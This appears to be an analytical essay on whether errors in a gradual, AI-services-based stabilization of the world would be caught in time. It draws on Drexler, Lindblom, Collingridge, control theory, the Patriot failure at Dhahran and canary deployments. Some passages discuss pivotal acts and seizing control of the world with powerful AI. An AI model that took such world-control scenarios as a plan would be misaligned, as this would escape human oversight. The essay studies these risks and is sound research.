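# Would mistakes in a gradual, AI-run stabilization of the world show up in time to be fixed?

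## The claim that gradual stabilization can correct its mistakes

In discussions of AI risk, stabilization means lasting protection of the world against catastrophe from advanced AI, whether a system pursues goals its makers never intended or people use it against others. No such protection exists today. Some writers hope to build it gradually, using many AI systems that each do a limited job, such as finding weaknesses in software. Others expect this piecemeal approach to fail, and think only a single decisive act by whoever first controls a powerful enough AI would work.

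Gradual stabilization is attractive because people make mistakes in everything they build, and working in steps seems to leave room to notice and fix them, while a single irreversible act leaves none. But it has this advantage only if mistakes become visible while someone can still fix them, and it is far from clear that they would.

### AI services

The fullest account of the systems that a gradual plan would use is Drexler's (2019) *Reframing Superintelligence*, from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Drexler argued against the habit in earlier writing of picturing very advanced AI as a single agent that chooses whatever actions best serve its own aims. He started from what developers do. Research and development produces AI systems, those systems perform tasks, and he calls performing such a task a service. In a London talk of the same title, Drexler (2018) described the systems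 as doing "something that someone supposedly wants in bounded time with bounded resources".

Drexler's standard example is translation. A translator of chemistry books does better if it knows chemistry, so one can imagine a translation system that knows more about the world than any person does. It would still only turn one string of characters into another, which doesn't require plans about the future of the world. Other services do require planning. A self-driving car has to make decisions in traffic, and Drexler is willing to call it an agent, but one with a bounded task.

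AI research consists of tasks, so AI systems can take it over task by task. Drexler expects this to speed up progress until AI services can do nearly everything people want done, including developing new services. He calls the result comprehensive AI services.

Drexler's picture already includes a way to correct errors. A translation system does not redesign itself while it works. Developers build a stable product, test it before release, monitor its performance and replace it with a better version. Drexler's list of tasks for advanced AI includes monitoring, assessing user feedback and upgrading. People also keep the large choices. In the talk, he deliberately used a hard example, military planning, in which AI systems would present options with different trade-offs between the effect on the enemy, civilian deaths and opinion abroad, and commanders would choose among them. Strategy unfolds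 slowly enough for people to make these choices, but he grants that tactics often do not, and a service that has to block a cyberattack works at tactical speed.

Drexler acknowledges that services that can develop other services could still help someone build a dangerous agent or work directly for a malicious user. Part of his answer is to use other services for protection.

### Services as protection

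A patchwork of services, including police, local surveillance, military intelligence and arms control, already provides much of people's protection today. Drexler thinks its weakness is that many means of defence can also be used to attack. Deterrence depends on offensive weapons, so one country's precautions alarm its neighbours, who arm in turn. He asks how very capable AI services could address this problem, and sketches an "AI-stable world" in which physical security holds regardless of what hostile people or hostile AI systems want.

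In Drexler's sketch, some AI systems design attacks and others design defences before anyone is in a position to interfere. In simulated contests between them, the attackers have an advantage in quality and the defenders have far more resources. The resulting defences go into service early, with more equipment than they should need. Surveillance then tracks what untrusted actors could physically do, closely enough to put a reliable upper limit on the threat, and security measures with ample resources prevent it. Drexler thinks good design would allow fairly mild measures, while crude design would require strong interventions or tight limits on what people may possess. Nobody would first have to solve the problem of giving a general AI agent the right values, because the AI services would carry out security policies rather than try to optimize the world.

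This is, as he says, an abstract sketch. It is also less gradual than one might expect, because the defences have to be in place before an attack comes. Most of their faults therefore have to be found through simulated attacks rather than experience, and a simulation can reveal only the faults exposed by attacks it can represent.

Drexler discusses learning from experience in another part of the report, where he argues that large failures rarely come before small ones. Low-power chain reactions preceded nuclear explosions. Small aircraft crashed before large ones did. Image classifiers failed on a standard set of handwritten digits, then on a large collection of photographs, before machine vision failed in self-driving cars. He adds that developers constantly measure and compare their systems, and that they may study, avoid or tolerate an odd failure but will not ignore it.

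If Drexler is right, a gradual plan gets its warnings without much harm. But his examples involve errors that are easy to notice. A crashed aircraft is obvious, and a misread digit can be checked against the right answer in the test data. His optimism is also conditional. If computing hardware is already sufficient for broadly superhuman AI when suitable software arrives, change could be faster than anything in the past. He claims only that this *need* not bring unavoidable surprises, provided that developers stay cautious and think like security engineers.

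### The pivotal act

A pivotal act is one large action, usually by a single actor with powerful AI, that ends the danger from other AI projects. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others who think such an act is necessary argue that the means of building dangerous AI will spread, so some careless or hostile project will eventually build it, however careful the first project was. They think partial protections would at best delay this, so someone has to stop the other projects altogether. Andrew Critch thinks that intending to carry out a pivotal act is itself dangerous.

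Drexler does not discuss pivotal acts under that name, but he lists difficulties for a similar scenario, in which an extremely powerful agent takes control of the world and optimizes it according to human values. It seems impossible to define those values in a way that people would generally accept, or to build a system that they would trust with the job. An attempt to take control, open or secret, would also be hard to make without provoking powerful opponents into acting first. The difficulty of defining values is a weak objection to a pivotal act that only disables dangerous projects and then stops, but the risk of provoking opponents applies to such an act in full.

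### Three services that could go wrong

Three example services will make mistakes easier to discuss. People already run a counterpart of each by hand or with ordinary software.

In automatic patching, an AI system searches a program for flaws that an attacker could exploit, writes a correction (a patch), tests it and sends it to the machines that run the program. A bad patch may stop the program from working, fix the old flaw only partly or add a new one.

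Companies that synthesize DNA make it to order from a sequence of letters sent by the customer. A screening service compares each sequence with those of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins, and holds back a suspicious order until a person has looked at it. If the service holds back a harmless order, it will find out within days because the customer will complain, but it may not find out that it let a dangerous order through, because that customer has every reason to keep quiet.

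Training the most capable AI systems takes very large numbers of specialized chips and a great deal of electricity. A service monitoring large computing sites could therefore combine operators' reports with data on chip sales and power use to look for big undeclared training runs. This is a fairly direct example of what Drexler wants from surveillance, an upper limit on what untrusted actors can do. If the service underestimates what can be done with a small site, the limit will be wrong, and the service will keep reporting no problems.

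### The claim as an argument

The case for gradual stabilization usually appears as a general confidence in learning by doing. Spelled out, it needs four premises:

1. Each step is small.
2. A mistake in a step becomes visible.
3. Someone recognizes it as a mistake before the point of no return, the moment after which nobody can repair the harm.
4. Someone can repair it, and will.

Therefore gradual stabilization is safer than one irreversible act.

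The first premise is ambiguous because "small" can mean several things. A patch may change a single line of code and reach a hundred million machines by evening. A screening rule may apply at only one company and let through the one dangerous order it needed to stop. The argument needs a limit on the harm a step can do before anyone intervenes, and neither a small change nor a small number of users guarantees that.

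Premise 2 can also hold when premise 3 does not. If machines crash more often after a patch, the mistake is visible, in that someone who looked could observe its effects, but engineers who blame faulty hardware have not yet recognized it. Premise 4 adds a practical and a political condition. David Collingridge's work on the control of technology gives reason to doubt that either will be met, because people have often come to depend on a technology by the time they know its harms.

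The premises have to hold for every mistake that could be catastrophic, and a gradual plan has many steps in which to make one. Suppose it has *n* steps, each with a probability *q* of a mistake that does irreparable harm before anyone repairs it. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which is about 37 percent when *q* is one in a thousand and *n* is a thousand. Real steps are not independent. If lessons from early steps arrive in time, they should lower *q* for later ones, and the gradual plan relies on this. However, a fault common to many steps could make matters worse.

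Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion does not quite follow. Preferring gradual stabilization to a pivotal act also requires assuming that disaster will not strike while the steps are under way, which defenders of a pivotal act deny.

### Lindblom and the virtue of small steps

People had confidence in small steps long before the debate about AI. The best-known statement of this view in political science is Lindblom's (1959) article on public administration, *The science of "muddling" through*, which imagines an official responsible for inflation policy. The official could list every value at stake, from full employment to the protection of small savings, rate all possible outcomes, and then compare every policy, from abolishing prices and markets to removing all public controls. Or he could set himself the fairly simple goal of keeping prices level and disregard most other values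 for the time being.

Lindblom called the exhaustive procedure the root method and the modest one the branch method, which his readers mostly remember as muddling through. According to the University of Utah course notes *Muddling Through*, people using the root method settle their values before they analyze policies, while in the branch method choosing goals and analyzing what to do are closely intertwined.

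He argued that it avoids serious and lasting mistakes in several ways. Acquisition Talk's *DoD should control R&D programs incrementally, not through lifecycle controls predicted up-front* (2020), a blog post on American defence procurement, reprints the passage. The policy-maker learns from past steps about the probable effects of further similar steps. He need not attempt big jumps that would require predictions beyond anyone's knowledge, because he expects each decision to be followed by another. He can test his earlier predictions as he goes, and he can often remedy a past error fairly quickly, more quickly than if the steps were larger and further apart.

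The post applies this to weapons research. It criticises a budget process that requires officials to estimate a programme's lifetime cost at the outset, and therefore to predict future threats, technologies and even the state of the economy. That complaint about false precision seems fair. The argument understandably appeals to people who think about AI, where forecasts also have a poor reputation.

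Each of Lindblom's advantages depends on a condition, though. Knowledge of past steps helps if the next step is similar, and a prediction can be tested before the next move if the result is in by then. He wrote that errors can "often" be repaired "fairly quickly". Inflation is a favorable example for him because statistical offices publish prices every month and shoppers notice changes in between.

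### The objection, and four kinds of error

Robert Goodin and Ilmar Waldner questioned those conditions in a 1979 article, *Thinking Big, Thinking Small, and Not Thinking at All*. They argued that learning by small steps fails when effects appear only beyond a threshold or appear late. Policy-makers can't learn from steps below the threshold what will happen above it. When effects are late, they take further steps before they see the result of the first.

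Morone and Woodhouse, who had worked for Lindblom at Yale and name him as their main intellectual debt, raised the same worry in *Averting Catastrophe* (1988). They accept that people learn to decide complex questions by making errors and attending to them, but they argue that environmental hazards interfere with this process. A "trial" may cover a very large area, even the whole globe, so that a single error endangers billions of people. Some harm is irreversible or nearly so. A polluted aquifer, for example, can take centuries to recover. Evidence also arrives late, by about twenty-five years for the pesticide DDT and even longer for lead and asbestos. Finally, there is too much to watch. American industry was using more than sixty thousand chemicals, and just collecting the information needed to decide which ones deserved attention might have overwhelmed regulators.

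An error does more damage when the trial is large or the harm is permanent. Delay and sheer number affect whether anyone notices the error, which is a bigger problem for the gradual plan because people at least respond to a bad error that everyone can see.

Morone and Woodhouse studied toxic chemicals, nuclear power, research on recombinant DNA, the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect, and were surprised to find no catastrophe in the United States from such technologies. The reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 exposed poor management and errors in maintenance, operation and design, yet the average dose to residents within fifty miles was less than 1 percent of what they receive in a year from natural and other background sources. Supporters of gradual stabilization hope its mistakes will be like this one, plainly visible and with very little harm to public health. But in the cases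 the book describes, regulators supplemented trial and error by building protections in advance against the worst outcomes, leaning towards caution where they were uncertain, and testing for harm without waiting for experience.

The paper acknowledges that the good record also has a weakness as evidence, because the bad consequences may not have emerged yet. Its example is cancers caused by chemicals from the previous twenty years. A period without visible harm is only weak evidence of safety if the harm would take at least that long to appear.

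Economists have since modeled this idea mathematically. In Liski and Salanié's *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, some quantity accumulates, and pushing it to a new high may trigger a catastrophe after a random delay. At any moment, a catastrophe may therefore already be under way because of past experiments. They call this the legacy of the past and show how to measure it from prior beliefs and the history of the levels reached. They also find that the best policy may be to stop experimenting and resume later.

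A much simpler calculation of the same general kind gives a feel for the problem. Let *p* be the initial probability that a step has set off a catastrophe, and let the delay be exponentially distributed with an average of *d* years. After *t* years without incident, the probability that one is on its way has fallen to

*p*·e^(−*t*/*d*) / (1 − *p* + *p*·e^(−*t*/*d*)).

If *p* is 10 percent and *d* is ten years, one quiet year lowers the figure to about 9.1 percent, and ten quiet years lower it to about 3.9 percent. A developer who expands a service every few months because its record is clean would learn almost nothing from that record about harms of this kind.

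According to *Muddling-through and deep learning for managing large-scale uncertain risks*, feedback that is sparse, delayed, uncertain or incomplete undermines collective learning even when everyone's incentives agree. The article draws on machine learning, where methods for training many interacting agents formalize parts of muddling through, and suggests that organizations could adapt some of the same principles.

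These failures of feedback suggest four kinds of error in AI services under phased deployment, where a service is released to a growing share of users or places, with a check before each expansion. A rare error causes harm in so few cases that a small trial will probably include none of them, like a patch that corrupts data only under an unusual combination of settings. A delayed error causes harm long after it occurs, as when a screening service approves an order for DNA that the buyer uses years later. A scale-dependent error is harmless in a small deployment but harmful in a large one, as when a patching service installs the same component everywhere and a single flaw in it lets an attacker into every machine. A concealed error is already present, but the available checks don't reveal it, as when a monitoring service correctly counts the computing sites on its list but the list is incomplete.

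One mistake can belong to several of these kinds. For example, if a DNA screening rule misses one dangerous sequence in a million orders, a trial with ten thousand orders will most likely contain no such miss. If it does contain one, the only person who could report it is the customer who wanted the DNA.

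## When a mistake is found in time

A mistake is found in time if someone recognizes it early enough to fix it. That depends on several delays, and a plan that seems to allow quick correction may keep only one of them short. Engineers have long studied such delays in computers that must keep working when a part fails, and the term "error latency" comes from their work.

### Error latency in computers

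Shin and Lee (1984), in *Error Detection Process*, define error latency as the time between the occurrence of an error in a computer and its detection. An error here is a wrong piece of information, and a fault is the defect that produces it. Suppose a memory cell is stuck at zero. The fault produces no error as long as programs store only zeros there, and Shin and Lee call this period fault latency. Error latency begins when a program stores a one and gets back a zero.

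*The Error Latency of a Fault in a Sequential Digital Circuit* (Shedletsky and McCluskey, 1976) uses the term differently, for the delay between a fault and the first wrong output. In a later article, Shin and Lee noted that nobody can directly observe when a fault produces an error. Earlier studies had therefore measured only the sum of the two delays. Shin and Lee proposed an indirect way to separate them.

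How long an error lasts depends on how it is detected. Circuits that check every signal catch an error immediately, but only if it comes from a kind of fault their designers planned for. Checks on a program's overall behavior, such as a limit on its running time, catch an error once its effects are obvious. Diagnostic tests can find a fault before it causes an error, but a complete test usually takes too long to run during normal work. An AI service could have rough equivalents of all three: automatic checks on each output, monitoring of results and occasional audits.

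While an error goes undetected, the computer may finish its task and pass on a wrong result. Even if a check catches it before then, the error may have contaminated the work done in the meantime. Recovery therefore tends to take longer when the error latency (the time before detection) is long, because more work has to be undone.

Shin and Lee assume that the computer has no design faults and fails only because a part breaks. But most mistakes in a gradual stabilization would be mistakes of design or judgement, and people can see the harm from such a mistake without recognizing what caused it.

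### The timing condition

For mistakes of this broader sort, error latency is the time from the making of a mistake until someone recognizes it as a mistake. It consists of the wait until harm appears, the wait until someone notices the harm, and the wait until someone identifies its cause. Correction time then runs until the repair has taken effect, and consists of the time needed to decide on a repair and the time needed to carry it out. The timing condition is

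error latency + correction time < time to the point of no return,

with the time to the point of no return counted from the moment of the mistake.

Suppose an automatic patching service installs a patch in a hospital's record system. Three weeks later, an end-of-month job runs for the first time since the patch and begins to corrupt records. A clerk notices a wrong entry two weeks after that, and engineers blame a failing disk for another week before they find that the patch is responsible. Error latency is six weeks. The hospital needs two days to decide what to do and four days to restore its records from a copy made before the corruption began. But if it keeps copies for twenty days, it deletes the last clean one on day 41, the day before the engineers find the cause, and deciding or restoring faster would not have helped.

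People can sometimes fix a mistake without waiting for visible harm or a diagnosis. An audit may find the bad patch before it has corrupted anything, and engineers may withdraw the latest patch on suspicion, without knowing what is wrong with it. But if the first visible harm is already irreparable, only a check that works before any harm appears can help.

The condition applies to each mistake separately, so a short average delay is not enough. If the total delay follows an exponential distribution and averages half of the available time, about 13.5 percent of mistakes would still miss the deadline. Planners would also need to know the error latency and the deadline, and they often don't know the deadline. The most direct evidence on error latency is how long AI companies have taken to notice errors in their own systems.

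### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) deals with much the same problem. Collingridge thought people seldom know about a technology's harmful effects while they are still able to change it. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about the harm to justify changing it. Once the harm is apparent, control has become "costly and slow". He called this the dilemma of control and illustrated it with the car. In 1908 it would have been simple to change how people built and used cars, but impossible to foresee air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Those harms are obvious today, but the changes are now hard to make.

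Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains that change becomes difficult because technologies come to depend on each other, so altering one means altering many. In the timing condition, this means that correction time grows with error latency. Suppose a repair would take two weeks if it began at once, each week the mistake goes unrecognized adds half a week, and the point of no return comes after twenty weeks. Someone then has to recognize the mistake within twelve weeks, whereas they would have eighteen if the repair time stayed at two weeks.

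Many writers had tried to escape the dilemma through better prediction. Collingridge thought this hopeless for new technologies, because people choose among them without even a complete list of what could happen. He recommended making decisions that are easy to correct, which he called corrigible. If a highly corrigible decision is mistaken, people can discover the mistake quickly and cheaply, and it does only a little harm, which they can also undo quickly and cheaply.

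Collingridge's definition of a corrigible decision requires more than the timing condition does. A mistake found and repaired in time might still be ruinously expensive, and he would not call the decision behind it corrigible. But his definition mentions no point of no return, so it doesn't specify what "quickly" is measured against. For a catastrophic mistake, the relevant comparison is with the time left before the harm is permanent.

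### Can anyone price correctability?

Collingridge admitted that corrigible systems usually cost more. Croy objects that if developers are as ignorant as Collingridge supposes, they can't decide how much more to pay. A developer can't spend everything on finding and repairing errors, so it needs some estimate of what monitoring will cost, how much damage errors will do and how long they will take to fix. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring cars for air pollution, because nobody had foreseen the problem or had the means to measure it. The money might also be wasted, if the errors turn out to be rare or trivial. Croy thinks a less flexible approach can be at least as reasonable when a problem is pressing, as in the search for an AIDS treatment.

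He makes a similar point about Collingridge's advice to keep options open. Every decision closes some options and opens others. A developer should care about keeping the desirable ones, and picking those out requires foresight.

Collingridge held that one can judge a system's flexibility without knowing how the system will interact with its surroundings. For example, a controller can learn how long an adjustment takes to work before knowing which adjustments will be necessary. Croy replies that people build technology to achieve something, and that whether flexibility is worth what people give up for it depends on what the surroundings do to the system.

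Both have a point, because price and value are different things. The operator of a patching service can find out how long it takes to withdraw a patch from a million machines by doing it, and can work out the cost of storing older versions, without guessing what will be wrong with the next patch. Detection often does require such a guess, because an instrument has to measure something in particular, as in Croy's example of air pollution. Collingridge's claim therefore holds up fairly well for correction time, much less well for error latency, and hardly at all for the time to the point of no return.

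Croy is right that the value of correctability depends on the errors, so judging that value requires predicting something about them. A law review article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, compares Collingridge's dilemma with about forty years of later experience in environmental and safety regulation and finds that the dilemma is real but less disabling than its starkest versions suggest. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways. A new engine still burns fuel, and chemists know what combustion releases, so regulators could predict the kind of harm without predicting everything the technology would do to society. This supports Croy's view that prediction is a matter of degree. In his example, people could foresee the consequences of electric cars in 1990 far better than anyone in 1908 could foresee those of the car.

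Nuclear power and civil aviation are harder cases for him. Their possible accidents are too complicated to list reliably, but engineers had a rough idea of how terrible a failure could be, and that was enough to justify the expense of several layers of protection. The article counts nuclear power as a success despite Chernobyl, which killed about thirty-five people soon after the accident and is projected to cause 4,000 more early deaths from cancer. It attributes the success partly to favorable circumstances. Technically competent organizations run a fairly small number of plants, which makes it easier to monitor them and spread lessons.

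AI services would not always have such favorable conditions. The article considers some risks hard to manage, including those that depend strongly on how people respond to an innovation and those that come from broad, vaguely defined capabilities. Biologists at least partly know the dangers of the organisms that a DNA-screening service deals with, but a service that looks for undeclared computing sites has to find people who change their behavior to avoid it.

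Regulators typically let a harmful activity expand before they brought it under control, as when they allowed millions of dirty cars onto the road before making manufacturers clean them up. The article counts this as success only if nature does not collapse suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime. So the good record comes largely from harms that were far from a point of no return.

### When harm feeds on itself

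Some harms grow faster the larger they are, such as a computer worm that gets in through a flawed patch and copies itself from machine to machine, or an epidemic. *Challenges in control of Covid-19* (Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues, 2020) estimated from European data that cases doubled about every three days before governments intervened, and that an intervention's effect typically became visible after nine days. In the United Kingdom, daily confirmed cases rose about eightfold in the nine days after the government first told people with symptoms to isolate themselves, and during that time nobody could tell from the figures how well the advice was working.

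Control theory, the mathematics of steering a system by reacting to measurements of it, sets a limit on such delays. Let *x* be the amount of harm, which left alone grows at a rate *a*. Responders push it down with a strength *k*, but their effort reflects the amount of harm that existed a time *d* ago:

*x*′(*t*) = *a*·*x*(*t*) − *k*·*x*(*t* − *d*).

Here *d* is the time between a change in the harm and the effect of the response to it, including noticing, diagnosing, deciding and repairing. Without a delay, any response *k* stronger than the growth rate *a* brings the harm down to zero. Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025) show in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* that no choice of *k* works once *a*·*d* reaches 1.

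The reason comes out of the borderline case, in which *x* swings around zero forever with swings that neither grow nor die away. Putting a swing of frequency *ω* into the equation gives two requirements:

*k*·cos(*ωd*) = *a* and *k*·sin(*ωd*) = *ω*.

Write *θ* for *ωd*. Dividing one requirement by the other gives tan *θ* = *ω*/*a*, and therefore

*a*·*d* = *θ* / tan *θ*.

At the shortest delay that allows such a swing, *θ* is between zero and a quarter turn. An angle in that range, measured in radians, is always smaller than its tangent, so *a*·*d* is below 1 for any *k*. The product is close to 1 only when *θ* is close to zero, meaning *k* is barely larger than *a*.

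A harm that doubles every month has a growth rate of ln 2, or about 0.69 per month, so the longest tolerable delay is 1/0.69 months, a little over six weeks. Uncorrected for that long, the harm would grow to about 2.7 times its original size.

A more forceful response shortens the delay the system can tolerate, to about 27 days if *k* is twice the growth rate and about 12 days if it is five times the growth rate. Responders who act on old figures keep pushing after the harm has fallen, then ease off for too long while it returns, and these swings get larger as they push harder.

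Six weeks is also optimistic because it assumes a response tuned exactly to a known growth rate. Casella (2020), in *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled on the basis of daily test*, asked how much delay a government could tolerate if it was unsure how effective its restrictions would be. He added up the time until infected people got tested, the time until laboratories reported, and two to four days for deciding and acting. To leave a reasonable margin for error, the total had to be less than about 0.225 of the doubling time. For a harm that doubles every month, that limit is just under a week.

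In the four outbreaks Casella examined, total delays were nine to twelve days, while cases doubled every four to six days even after growth had first slowed. He concluded that governments could not hold such an epidemic at a tolerable level by continually adjusting restrictions. They could suppress it by imposing and maintaining measures strong enough that each infected person infected fewer than one other on average. Even with such measures, reported active cases in Italy peaked at about eight times their level when the measures began, and in France at about ten times. Casella fitted his simple model by hand, and he acknowledges that no theorem extends the limit to every possible policy.

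The operator of an AI service can also do something like suppression, by switching the service off completely instead of trying to tune it. This can work after a longer delay than tuning can, if people can still repair the harm done by then and can manage without the service.

Prediction can also get around the limit. Kunisch and Rodrigues base the response on an estimate of the system's state when the response takes effect, allowing for corrections already under way. With a good enough model, this can stabilize a system despite a longer delay. A design in *Effects of Roots of Maximal Multiplicity on the Stability of Some Classes* (2020) combines two measurements that also reflect earlier corrections, and can work with delays of up to 2/*a*, twice the simple limit. Both methods require knowledge of how the harm behaves, and little is known about that when the error is new, which is another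 form of Croy's objection.

The equation also leaves out several other things. It has no point of no return, so a harm that it shows falling to zero may in reality first pass the level at which it becomes permanent. It lets the harm grow without limit, whereas a worm runs out of machines to infect. It describes a continual effort to reduce the harm, but a single repair of the underlying flaw may be enough to end it. It also doesn't include attackers who change their methods. Other models give different limits. In *Planning interventions in a controlled pandemic* (2022), for instance, the critical delay depends on the average time people remain infectious. The six weeks are a rough guide to one kind of process, and a harm that does not feed on itself needs a different calculation.

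### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 soldiers and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*, wounded 97 people. A Patriot missile battery assigned to protect the Dhahran air base did not fire. The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, examined the software and repeated the key calculations. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) attributes the failure to an error in how the battery's computer calculated time.

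After the Patriot's radar detected something that looked like a Scud, the computer predicted where the object would appear next. It then processed signals only from that part of the sky, known as the range gate. For the prediction it needed the missile's velocity and the time of the last detection. The system's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer had to convert this count before it could use it. With only 24 bits available, the conversion lost a little precision, and it lost more as the count grew. The gate therefore drifted away from the target the longer the battery stayed switched on. GAO gives the following figures:

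| Hours of continuous running | Timing error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The designers intended the Patriot for Europe, where it would shoot at Soviet aircraft flying at up to twice the speed of sound and move on after a few hours. In Saudi Arabia and Israel, it stood in fixed positions and faced missiles flying at about five times the speed of sound. These conditions made dangerous an error that had hardly mattered in the original role.

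On 11 February, the Army's Patriot Project Office in Alabama received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. Its engineers confirmed the loss of accuracy, wrote a correction and released the new software on 16 February. On 21 February, the office told Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the gate and that a software change was on its way, but it did not say how long was too long. By 25 February, the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than a hundred hours, and the new software arrived the next day.

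The correction took fifteen days from the Israeli report, but it was needed within fourteen. Writing the software took five days and delivering it took ten. Army officials blamed the late arrival on the difficulty of arranging transport in wartime.

But crews could also fix the problem by switching the system off and on again, which took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. According to GAO, doing this every few hours would have prevented any significant shift. The project office only had to tell crews when to do it, and it had enough information to work that out. The shift grew in proportion to running time, and the system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 percent. If eight hours produced a 20 percent shift, about twenty hours would produce 50 percent. The Army did not use the Israeli data to make this calculation. Officials assumed that nobody would run a battery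 long enough for it to fail, so they saw no need for more detailed instructions.

The delay that mattered most was therefore in understanding the problem. The engineers had found the cause of the drift within days, but nobody worked out how it would affect a battery left switched on. The vague warning went out on 21 February, about a hundred hours before the attack. If it had included an instruction to restart every eight hours, crews could have corrected the clock many times before the Scud came, while the new software was still in transit. A working Patriot would at least have been looking in the right place, though it might still have missed.

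The Army had also made the error harder to find. Patriots had no built-in performance recorder, and American commanders decided against using external ones because they feared that a recorder might unexpectedly shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use them, and found the drift in the recordings. The American decision resembles the choice that worried Croy, because the commanders could name a risk of recording but could not know what they would learn from it. Croy advised trying a variety of approaches in such cases and making sure that some of them are correctable. The two armies provided that variety by accident, because they ran the same equipment differently.

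No one could have calculated when it would be too late to fix the mistake, either. After about twenty hours, the battery could no longer track a Scud, and it stayed that way for more than eighty hours. A restart would have fixed it at any time before an Iraqi crew launched a missile at the area it was guarding.

Today a developer can send new software to most connected machines within hours. That would have saved nearly all of the ten days that delivery took, but it would not have led anyone to ask the crews how long they kept their batteries running.

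## What phased deployment catches reliably

Because fast delivery spreads a bad update as quickly as a good one, large software companies usually send a change to a few machines first and watch what happens before sending it to the rest. Drug companies do much the same with patients, over years instead of hours. Both have done this long enough to show which mistakes phased deployment tends to reveal in time to fix them.

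### Canary releases

Engineers call the first small release a canary, after the birds that miners took underground as an early warning of gas. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter from the company's books on keeping large services running, defines canarying as a partial, time-limited deployment of a change and its evaluation. Engineers test the change first, but no test environment matches the real service exactly, so some defects get through.

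Engineers install the new version on a small share of the machines and leave the old version on the rest as a control group. Both groups handle users' requests. For a set period, a monitoring program compares them on a few measurements, such as how many requests fail and how long the answers take. If the new version does clearly worse, the release system automatically restores the old one or calls an engineer. If the new version does about as well, it goes to a larger share of machines, and the comparison starts again.

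Google's example is a new version that fails 20 percent of requests. Released everywhere, it would spoil a fifth of the service until someone fixed it. On a canary with 5 percent of the traffic, it spoils only 1 percent. Roughly, the harm before withdrawal is

share of traffic × failure rate × time until withdrawal,

so a canary does provide the limit on harm that the first premise of the gradual plan needs. However, a footnote in the chapter says that the calculation leaves out incidents such as data leaks. Withdrawing the new version does not bring leaked records back, and the records of 5 percent of customers may be quite enough for a thief.

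The control group is essential. A failure rate of 1 percent across the whole service could be mistaken for normal variation, but 20 percent in the group with the change and almost none in the control group is unmistakable. Comparing the service before and after a change works less well, because people use it differently on a Sunday and a Monday. The two groups often share databases and networks, however, so a faulty change can slow down both and shrink the difference between them. Google recommends checking the service against fixed standards as well.

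The waiting period is hard to choose. Some faults appear only under heavy load, so a canary that runs at a quiet hour will miss them. If the service processes long jobs, such as video encoding, the canary has to last for at least one whole job. But a company that releases twenty versions a day can't wait long for any of them. Adding measurements doesn't easily solve this, because each one brings false alarms, and operators who get too many will ignore the canary or switch it off. Google suggests a dozen measurements at most.

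The navigation company Waze estimates that canaries can prevent a quarter of its incidents, including most of those that users would notice (Davidovich and Chamley, *Canary analysis*). CloudKitchens, which runs kitchens for delivery restaurants, puts more than 80 percent of its releases through a canary, and Dauginis and Chen, in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, expect companies to need such checks more as AI writes more of their code. Both companies are describing their own practice, and Waze's figure does not come from a trial.

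### Microsoft's measurements

*Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the system of the same name that monitors updates to Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. Azure's teams carry out more than 300 deployments a day, and about 45 percent of its clusters of machines receive several on the same day. When something breaks, it is often hard to tell which update, if any, caused it.

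An Azure update must pass through three environments, called Stage, Canary and Pilot, before it reaches the main service, where it goes to lightly used regions first. Throughout, Gandalf collects reports of crashes, failed requests and poor performance. It forecasts the normal number of each type of fault from the previous thirty days and flags any count more than four standard deviations from the forecast. It then looks for an update that could be responsible. It treats each fault as evidence that an update the machine had already received was the cause, and as evidence against any update that arrived later. It also rules out an update if too many of the machines with the fault had not received it. Finally, a classifier trained on earlier cases determines whether the damage is extensive enough to stop the rollout.

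Gandalf does this at two speeds. A quick analysis covers the hour before and the hour after an update and reaches a decision in about five minutes. A slower one covers thirty days and takes about three hours.

In 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in updates to the software on the machines that run customers' programs. Its alarms about such updates were correct 92.4 percent of the time, and it stopped 99.2 percent of the suspicious updates before they reached the main service. Li and colleagues also report 100 percent recall, which normally means that a system detected every real fault. Here it means only that no bad update caused a high-impact outage, so Gandalf may have missed smaller faults.

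Microsoft reports that Gandalf had a recall of 99.8 percent over more than 1,200 deployments of the services that manage those machines. Gandalf raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two real faults, so it detected 37 of 39 faults, or 94.9 percent. The 99.8 percent figure is close to the share of all deployments in which Gandalf missed nothing, and the great majority of those had no faults to detect. Even 94.9 percent is impressive, although Microsoft was measuring its own product and could count only the faults that someone eventually found.

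Some of the faults appeared late. After one update to networking software, machines in the Canary environment began to crash 24 to 72 hours later, because the installation had skipped a firmware upgrade on one version of the hardware. The slower analysis correctly linked the crashes to the update, even though many other updates had arrived in the meantime. In another case, an update deleted an important folder without any immediate effect. An update to a customer's operating system later failed because the folder was missing, and Gandalf attributed the failure to the customer's update rather than to the deletion.

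Gandalf's scoring makes the second kind of result more likely. In the simplest case, a single fault within an hour of an update counts fifteen times as much against that update as one more than three days later. Suspicion of an update also fades as it gets older. This suits Azure, where most catastrophic faults appear within an hour. When Li and colleagues removed the fading, precision (the share of alarms that are correct) fell by 58.8 percent and recall by 12.7 percent. But this accuracy depends on the assumption that an old update is unlikely to be the cause of a new fault. For an AI service whose mistakes took months to do harm, the same assumption would direct engineers to the wrong change.

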